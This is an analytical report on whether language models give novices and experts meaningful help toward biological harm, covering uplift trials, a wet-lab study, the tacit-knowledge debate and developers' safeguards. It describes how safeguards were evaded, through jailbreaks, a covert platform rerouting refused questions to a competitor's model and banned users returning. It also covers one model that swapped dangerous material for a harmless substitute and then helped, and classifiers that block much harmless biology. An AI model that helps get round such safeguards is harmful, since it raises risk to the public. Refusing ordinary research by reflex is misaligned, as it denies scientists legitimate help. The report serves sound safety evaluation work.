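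That August, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere thought current language models did not increase the risk of a bioweapon, partly because there was too little data to train them on. The two trials were too small to support such a firm conclusion, and OpenAI's gains, though uncertain, were all in the same direction. The biologists also seemed to gain more than the students, yet the largest trials since have recruited novices.

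Anthropic later asked novices to write plans with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then with Claude Opus 4, and saw more benefit. The Opus 4 result contributed to the ASL-3 precautions of May 2025. But even the best plan in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants and that most gave people a single model, whereas a real attacker could consult several.

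### Exam questions with and without a model

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, therefore gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, including the VCT. Participants in the model condition could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, several Claude models and others, and compare the models' answers. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

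Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy took the written tests over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific or technical training and some programming experience, did the longer design and coding problems. Each usually did one problem, in one condition only.

Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with the internet alone answered roughly 5% of questions correctly. From that baseline, the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of about 18% with models, close to the figure of just over 17% that Zhang and colleagues report. Novices with models therefore answered about three and a half times as many questions correctly. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of roughly 12% and 27%, and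 even the lower figure would be a large improvement.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Virologists without AI had averaged about 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for experts. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some of the novices' advantage may come from having more time.

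Models working alone usually did better than novices who used them. The models scored 49.2% in molecular biology, nearly twice the novices' score, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where the novices scored 42.2%. Many participants seem to have seen a right answer and rejected it. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

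Checking an answer helps only someone who can recognise a mistake, and the participants were poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

The one clear exception to the models' lead was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because a few participants had found the exact questions online, so web searches may explain some of the novices' advantage.

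Models gave no benefit on a long virology design problem, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the published paper containing the key method, which suggests that models helped on other problems partly by finding the right source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models had refused to answer, which may also have affected the result.

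The trial has other weaknesses. All the evidence from the written tests comes from ten people, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating models or writing prompts that an ordinary novice would lack. Participants also knew which condition they were in. Most of those who took the written tests were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for a good score, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep trying without a model. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

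Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because the percentage comes from what participants chose to write, and many of the questions were ordinary science problems that a good safeguard should let through.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

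The novices in the trials described above did no laboratory work, but in 2025 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a small pilot in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Some had only the internet, and the others also had OpenAI's o1. The group with o1 did somewhat better, but with ten people the difference could easily have been luck. The pilot was mainly useful for learning how to run such a study.

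Active Site's trial was about fifteen times larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were closer than the general public to the "basic technical background" in the companies' thresholds.

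The trial randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 77 people in the model group could use every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the misuse classifiers switched off. The 76 in the internet group could read websites and watch videos, but a firewall blocked AI tools. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The graders did not know which group each participant was in.

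The trial used harmless materials to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of its five tasks formed the core: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

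Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the models gave no detectable help on this measure. Hong and colleagues had chosen this comparison as their main result before the trial began, which prevented them from picking a more favorable one afterwards.

The secondary results look better for the models:

- On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the models' favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for significance.
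- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures for that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But leaving out people who dropped out can bias a comparison, because they may have dropped out for different reasons in the two groups.
- The model group finished that task about six days sooner on average.
- When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them. In its plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisation counts 16 of 17.

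The lead on nearly every step is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Someone who starts a task early is likely to reach each later step too, so a single early lead can be counted many times. Most plausibly, models helped people start and make progress, but too few people finished to tell whether models also helped with finishing.

### What the interval rules out

The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models lowering the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

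Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks, but far fewer people did. At the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They also fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks together, and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that interval. The same calculation gives an 85.5% chance that language models help at all, and so about one chance in seven that they make no difference or lower the success rate.

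People sometimes cite 1.42 as this trial's result, but it comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues did after seeing the data, and it estimates something different from the main comparison. For the three core tasks, the pooled analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32, even though only four people in the model group finished them, against five in the other group. The estimate is above 1 because the analysis also uses results from the separate tasks, and the model group was ahead on most of those. Pooling is a reasonable way to handle such small numbers if the tasks are similar enough that results on one are informative about another. The cell-growing and DNA-assembly tasks may not be, since models seemed to help with growing cells but often gave bad advice on assembling DNA.

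Subject to those reservations, if the models of mid-2025 had made novices like these five times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. The claim that chatbots had already turned beginners into competent laboratory workers by that summer therefore looks wrong. Both a doubling of the success rate and no effect are well within the interval.

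The upper limit of 2.62 applies to an average task in a well-equipped laboratory. Gains at different steps of a real project can multiply, so three independent tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give a combined ratio of about 2.9 (1.42³). The pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks does not show this compounding. But the participants were given a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

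### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

The obvious explanation for the result is that the models could explain the work but, it seems, not give people the tacit knowledge, or practical skill, to do it. Results from the DNA-assembly task appeared to confirm this. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 asked for materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded in the laboratory, so if all 56 had a workable plan, nearly four in five of them failed to carry it out.

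In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had asked for several possible materials, including wrong ones, and later used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 33 used the right materials, and four of those used an unsuitable method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

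| Model group, DNA-assembly task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 77 | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Reached the hands-on work with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Choosing the plan required no laboratory skill. It was a computer task of the kind models are supposed to be good at, but the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong. Even someone with perfect laboratory technique would have failed with such a plan. Bad advice therefore explains part of the low success rate, and attributing all of it to tacit knowledge misclassifies about half of the 56.

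The recount weakens the appeal to tacit knowledge but doesn't remove it, because 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate among those 29 probably also overestimates how well the others would have done with better advice. Those who got the plan right may have been more careful or knowledgeable to begin with, and so better at lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the others would have made a different mistake later.

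If all 60 people who asked for materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. Better advice could therefore have about doubled the success rate on this task at most, but participants also had to grow cells and produce a virus to finish the core tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models, from 2026, no longer made several of the serious mistakes and coped better with poorly worded questions. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details to mention. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

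It could also find none. Nobody has given novices the 2026 models in a laboratory and counted how many finish. A correct answer helps only if the person asks for it, believes it and can carry it out, and in Zhang and colleagues' trial novices often did worse than the models they consulted. The counts in the table also cover only the model group, so they show where its members failed but not how much larger the difference between the groups would have been with better advice. Showing that would require the same recount for the internet group.

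### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term for too many different things. Published in October 2026, their essay draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. They arrange the skills by how long a beginner would take to acquire them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
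| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real obstacle, but they think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which many people have or could learn. American universities and colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical subjects in 2022. Every year, about 7,500 students, including schoolchildren, enter an international competition to engineer living things. Amateurs have set up laboratories at home. Written and filmed instructions are easy to find, and many procedures still work despite a few mistakes.

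This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence that they can learn it alone. Students have teachers, competition teams have advisers, and somebody else usually runs the laboratory. A person working in secret has to do without the part of tacit knowledge that Jia and colleagues call communal, which belongs to a group whose members know how to work together.

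In the laboratory trial, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a mentor or a model. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard for beginners, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. This result fits the essay's claim that lack of experience is a weak defence. The low success rates on assembling DNA and producing a virus fit the claim less well, although some of the failures on the DNA task came from wrong plans.

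What participants said about their tools strengthens the case for tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access increasingly believed that models would have helped. Those who used the models most were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that some of this lab work is easier to show than to describe.

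Participants' use of pictures complicates that explanation. They could photograph their work and ask a model what was wrong, which should help with visual judgements, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed with the cells, so the feature may not have helped much. Later models read images better, and a model giving instructions while watching through a headset camera could come closer to in-person teaching, but neither has been tested in a trial like this one.

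Whether a model can put tacit knowledge into words depends on the kind. Jia and colleagues describe "weak" tacit knowledge as judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, or that is hard to find. A model trained on enough papers and discussions can plausibly supply a lot of it, and rising scores on troubleshooting tests suggest that models do. "Somatic" knowledge is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle. A model can tell a person to practise, and perhaps what to practise, but the person still needs hours of practice.

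On this evidence, the need for practice seems to delay novices rather than stop them. A novice who can't do the work after eight weeks might be able to after a year, but no trial has lasted long enough to find out. The delay still protects people because it gives an attacker time to make mistakes, run out of money, lose interest or attract attention. How much it protects them depends on the attacker's patience, and trials with paid volunteers provide very little evidence about that.

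### People who already have training

The argument over tacit knowledge matters much less for people who already work in a laboratory. They have the manual skills, and if they lack anything, it is the expert judgement and specialised knowledge that a model might provide. Models could therefore bring trained people to a dangerous level of ability before novices, even though there are far fewer trained people.

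Anthropic has tested biologists on written work with and without AI models. In late 2025, it reported in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that PhD-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet on a task about reconstructing a virus. In 2026, it reported trials with 33 PhD-level biologists in the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Those with models earned 64% of the available marks on average and those without earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

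The ratio in the second trial is about 1.7, much lower than the one Zhang and colleagues found for novices. But the experts started from a higher score, which leaves less room for a large ratio, and their average rose by 27 percentage points while the novices' rose by about 12. The tasks were too different for either comparison to show who gained more. The Anthropic trials do show that a recent model can significantly improve the written work of people who already know a lot of biology. OpenAI's 2024 trial had found signs of this but had too few participants to confirm it.

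Anthropic ran these trials on its own models, and for good reasons readers can't inspect the full tasks or the marking. Still, a significant improvement among experts is an inconvenient finding for the company.

Expertise does not always protect people from a model's mistakes. In a small 2025 experiment by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, biologists with graduate training tried to predict the consequences of a biological danger outside their own specialties. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models invented things that misled them. The difference was not significant, and the models are now old, but the experiment suggests that biologists outside their own field may be closer to novices than their degrees imply.

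None of these trials involved laboratory work. No published wet-lab trial appears to have tested trained people, the group that most concerns many biosecurity experts. The closest substitute is evidence about how scientists use AI in their jobs. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The novice trials found a similar gap between computer and laboratory work. But working scientists choose when to use AI and have other help, so their experience can't show how much a model would help a biologist working alone.

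A trial with experts would be hard to run. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than students. Researchers can mark a known procedure against a known result, but they would need another way to judge a new design. The work would also need closer oversight, because the participants might be able to do something dangerous. The author wants pilots to begin now, while there is time to improve the methods.

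### Repeating the trial

Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial with novices was running. Its results came out about six months after it ended, by which time the models the participants had used were out of date. The METR author proposes running large trials about every six months, independently of any company's release schedule, with quick tests for models released in between.

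Money need not prevent this. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and most of that cost doesn't depend on how many models participants can use. Staff are harder to find. Four people spent more than a year preparing and running the trial, and few others have done similar work.

No repeat of the Active Site trial is publicly known to be under way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large wet-lab study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, but this is almost certainly the Active Site trial itself, which has already finished. The design is the same, with novices, a laboratory of the same safety level and a comparison group limited to the internet, and Hong and colleagues list the same two organisations among their funders.

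The Frontier Model Forum promised that an independent board of safety and security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. When the trial took place, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The Forum's members include the companies whose models the participants used, so its seat on the board was a conflict of interest. The researchers registered the main comparison in advance, and the people who marked the results did not know which group each participant was in. These measures left little room for a funder to influence the outcome. A future trial could avoid the conflict by keeping funders off the board.

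After forecasters had seen the first result, Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the outcome of a repeat with newer models. The forecasters expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They gave these answers before the recount showed how often a bad plan had been the problem. They may have overcorrected, because their first forecasts had been much too high.

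Until someone repeats the trial, companies must base decisions about new models on test scores and a laboratory result from 2025. The METR author thinks they should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because safeguards improve with use. On this view, waiting six months for the next trial is tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards when the result arrives, which it can't do for a model that anyone can download.

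## How well developers' own safeguards work

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain a filter, close an account or withdraw the model at any time, even after millions of people have started using it. By late 2026, the newest safeguards rarely missed the requests developers designed them to catch, at least when testers asked directly. They were much worse at telling dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Banned users could also return within days.

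### What happens to a request

When a user asks a chatbot about a virus, the provider's misuse classifier may read the question first and block it. If the question gets through, the model may decline to answer because of its refusal training. If the model does answer, a classifier may check the answer. Later, the company's staff may look at the exchange as part of a suspicious pattern. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found provider-side filters at all four companies whose models it tested: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

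In refusal training, the developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. Refusing then takes almost no extra computation, because the refusal comes from the same model that would otherwise have answered. The model also receives everything the user supplies, including attached data, so in principle it is the safeguard best placed to identify what a task involves. But training shapes many other behaviours too, and a later round aimed at one of them can weaken refusal.

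A misuse classifier is separate from the main model, so changing the main model does not alter the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company built the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Staff first wrote a "constitution", a set of rules that separates permitted content from restricted content. They used those rules to produce training examples, trained the classifiers on them and tested whether the classifiers caught restricted content. When a classifier detects a restricted task or a harmful answer, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

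No classifier can perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic adds a safety margin and also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones. Using a second model to read every exchange also costs money. Amodei wrote in his January essay that for some of Anthropic's models, the bioweapons classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of inference, the computing needed to answer users. A company that doesn't run such classifiers can charge slightly less or keep the savings.

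Account monitoring can reveal signs of misuse that a single exchange can't. Fifty questions may each look like ordinary research but add up to a worrying project, and only someone who can see them together will notice. Developers therefore have to pay investigators and keep records of what people ask, which takes away some of their users' privacy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that disclosed five cases of possible biological misuse, lists such records among the things the company needs to offer powerful biological models safely. Monitoring is also slow, and usually catches people only after the model has given them some help.

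Trusted access makes safeguards depend on one another. A company that switches off its classifiers for a vetted laboratory relies on its vetting and the model's refusals. If it has also trained the model not to refuse, vetting is almost the only safeguard left.

### Trusted access and GPT-Rosalind-6

Such access can widen quickly, as it did for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's models for life-science research. The biodefence programme began in May 2026, and an update to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced that eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply from 11 September. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.

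OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers the newest version's trust-based access, behaviour, system safeguards, and specific biological and chemical safeguards. Vetting is therefore one of several safeguards for this model. OpenAI relied more heavily on vetting for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June. It trained that version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and named trusted access as the primary safeguard.

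That choice makes sense for a laboratory that needs help with infectious disease, because a model that keeps refusing is no use to it. But it also means that someone who wants to cause harm could get a model with extra training in biology and fewer refusals than the public version. This could happen if OpenAI approves the wrong organisation, if the person works inside an approved one, or if they take over an approved user's account.

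For a related scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers only selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. It assesses them on governance and safety indicators, including their biosafety and security controls. These checks favour established organisations, because a small laboratory may do equally valuable work but have no service agreement and nobody to vouch for it.

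Anthropic's counterpart, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The company also restricts who can use its most capable line. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company provides that model to a set of vetted organisations because the model's skill at biology research and cybersecurity could be used for good or harm.

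### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is still only about a working day, and although novices would presumably need much longer to find a jailbreak themselves, they could use one that an expert shared. The improvement therefore protects the public only as long as the people who find jailbreaks keep them private or the developer fixes them quickly.

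Results look better without such tricks. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio tested several versions that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards switched on. One of SecureBio's tests consists of requests for help getting past synthesis screening, all of which a properly guarded model should refuse.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards in place | Requests refused |
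|---|---|---|
| Special test version | None | 0% |
| Early version | Refusal training, no biological classifiers | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Refusal training, no biological classifiers | 100% |
| Three production versions | All | 100% |

The early version's behavior was surprising because the pre-release versions of previous models had refused every request in this test, even without their classifiers. In some cases, the early version replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and then helped. This reduces the immediate danger, but SecureBio points out that the user might be able to apply the same help to the original material.

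Users of the finished product would not have received these answers simply by asking, because every production version blocked the requests throughout the testing. One layer of safeguards was faulty and another compensated, which is the purpose of layering them. The fault still mattered because companies may switch classifiers off for vetted users, and attackers sometimes get past them. In either case, the next defence would have been the model's own refusals, and it had almost stopped refusing this class of request. OpenAI repaired the fault before release.

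The dates show how little time everyone had:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access.
- 30 October: it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it received updated versions that were candidates for launch.
- 13 November: it delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

Outside testing clearly worked here. SecureBio took four days to find and report a fault that OpenAI had either missed or not yet corrected, and a corrected version arrived a week later. SecureBio could find the fault because OpenAI provided an early version with individual safeguard layers switched off. If it had tested only the finished product, it would have seen 100% refusals and no sign of a problem.

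But the whole process took 22 days from first access to release, and SecureBio had only a week with the launch candidates before its final report was due. A week is long enough to run fixed question sets and have virologists probe the model by hand, but far too short for a trial with volunteers. It also leaves little time to check whether a fix for one class of request has weakened something else. If the final report had identified a serious new problem, OpenAI would have had four days to fix the model or postpone the launch. The public learned of the episode on 2 December, about two weeks after the release, when SecureBio published its summary.

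The 100% figure also has limited meaning. If a model refused all 50 requests in a hypothetical test, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 6%. The test also covers only one kind of dangerous help, which OpenAI knew SecureBio would re-examine after the first report. It shows that the production safeguards recognise these requests, but provides little evidence of how they perform against someone who spends weeks trying to disguise them.

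### Five cases at Anthropic

The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September provide evidence from real users. They occurred between December 2025 and August 2026, and all involved working scientists. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names, countries and the organisms involved partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

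In one case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked every request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Staff then investigated because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its operators knew that customers disliked refusals and had arranged for a competitor's model to answer the questions Claude would not.

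Anthropic banned the accounts in May and told the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results. Even where the classifiers had worked perfectly, the ban that followed only interrupted the platform's access.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have given.

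The classifiers did little to hinder the remaining three projects. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. Two other researchers, both on state-supported programmes, used Claude for computer-based work on toxins, much of it with a stated medical purpose. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

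Anthropic says the classifiers let the toxin work through by design. It had built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas this was expert work on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The company closed the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, a rule that a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken.

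Anthropic had set the classifiers' scope when its models were weaker. Its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that those models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it focused the classifiers on novices. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so Fable 5 has much broader classifiers. These restrict virology, toxicology and molecular design, and would probably have caught all five projects.

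The broader classifiers still leave a gap, because requests that Fable 5's classifiers block go to Opus 5, the model that drafted the virus proposal in an hour. Opus 5 has classifiers too, but they allowed that proposal. An expert who is denied Anthropic's best biological help can therefore still get quite good help from the fallback model.

The cases show that scientists with ties to state institutions hide their identities to use American models, and that account bans do not keep them out for long. They don't show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon. They also don't show how common such use is, because the company selected them as notable examples. The closest thing to a count is the roughly 35 distinct research efforts found in a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for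 misuse.

None of the five cases involved a novice, the kind of user for whom Anthropic built its first safeguards. This could mean that those safeguards deter novices, that few novices try, or that investigators find it easier to spot a network of fake accounts than one person asking questions. The report doesn't include enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biological capability, because a classifier can't determine a user's intentions. The argument is convincing but incomplete, because the cases also show how hard the vetting would be. At least one of the researchers worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Anthropic also notes that the Soviet bioweapons programme employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed their research was basic or defensive. Such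 people would answer questions about their intentions honestly and still be working towards a weapon. Checks on the institution, its funders and the research itself would be more likely to catch this than checks on the individual.

### Holding models back

When safeguards are not good enough, a developer can restrict a model's use more broadly than it would like or withhold the model from the public. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It argued that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

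In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause was one of a set of voluntary steps meant to demonstrate the rules he wants governments to adopt, including compulsory testing and audits.

A company gives up revenue when it keeps a finished model off the market, so the hold is better evidence of concern than a warning would be. It suggests that Anthropic no longer expects its usual approach to be enough for the next models. That approach is to launch with a wide safety margin and narrow it later. The hold is weaker evidence of concern about biology in particular, because misuse filters also cover cyberattacks, where models had advanced faster, and the company could be waiting for better filters against those.

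The hold also applies only to general release, so it does not by itself prevent Anthropic from using a model internally or offering it to vetted customers. The company made the decision alone and can reverse it without outside approval. If other developers don't hold back similar models, customers may use those instead, much as the platform mentioned earlier sent its customers' questions to a competitor whenever Claude refused them.

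### False alarms and the people they affect

Attackers are so rare that nearly all the people stopped by safeguards are legitimate users. Suppose a company receives a million questions about biology, 10 of them dangerous, and its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous questions and 1% of harmless ones. It will stop about 10 dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones. A much less accurate classifier could easily make the product useless to biologists.

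pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5, a model promoted for drug discovery, would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with a more detailed account of harmless uses, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The change mainly benefited people who wanted help with lab results, symptoms, clinical work or studying.

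This is good evidence that a company can remove many false alarms within a couple of months. It is less clear whether safety suffered, because Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research but published no figure for how many it misses. Professional biologists gained little, since Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. In describing its special access scheme, OpenAI also concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

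Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well safeguards separate requests they should block from those they should allow. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 requests for help with protein design, arranged in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group describe the same kind of task, but one involves a harmless human protein, another a protein from an organism that laboratories must handle with special care, and the third a toxin or an organism under strict legal control. If a model refuses one request in a group and answers another, the reason should be the perceived danger of the subject, not the task.

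Weidener and colleagues put every request to 19 models five times. The share of requests refused ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models. The provider explained the difference, rather than the country a model came from. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. At that ratio, if other models refused 20% of some set of requests, Anthropic's would refuse 84%. The estimate is rough, with an interval from about 6 to 78 after allowing for how few models each company contributed.

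A model can refuse many requests without distinguishing dual-use requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this distinction with Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for harmless ones, which is the same measure as Mahato's selectivity. J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused the most, about 95% of all requests. Even if every request it answered had been harmless, it would still have refused about 85% of the harmless group, so its J was at most about 0.15. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often.

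Safeguards can also become more restrictive without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier Opus versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Of the Anthropic refusals, 99.8% gave the same general reason, that the request conflicted with safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a company-side filter was giving a standard response, rather than the models weighing each request.

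Blunt filters have the advantage of consistency. When the researchers varied the general instructions that accompany every request, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. A safeguard that depends so much on these instructions is hard to rely on, even if it is accurate under one set of them.

J is an imperfect measure of safety because the dual-use requests in RefusalBench all have a legitimate research purpose. A vetted vaccine laboratory would want a model to answer many of them, so a low J might be a good result for that laboratory. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 requests with a plainly harmful aim. Any well-behaved model ought to refuse these at least 95% of the time, and eight of the 19 models did.

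All four Anthropic models refused all the harmful requests, as did GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20. But GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, refused only 11%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96%, and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 45%. Protection can therefore vary widely between models from the same company. The smaller models may know less biology, in which case developers could reasonably apply fewer safeguards to them, though OpenAI has since classed even the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family as High.

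Nine of 18 frontier models tended to answer dual-use requests partially, adding warnings and leaving out some of the content. A benchmark that records only "refused" or "answered" counts these replies the same as full answers.

### Words and biology

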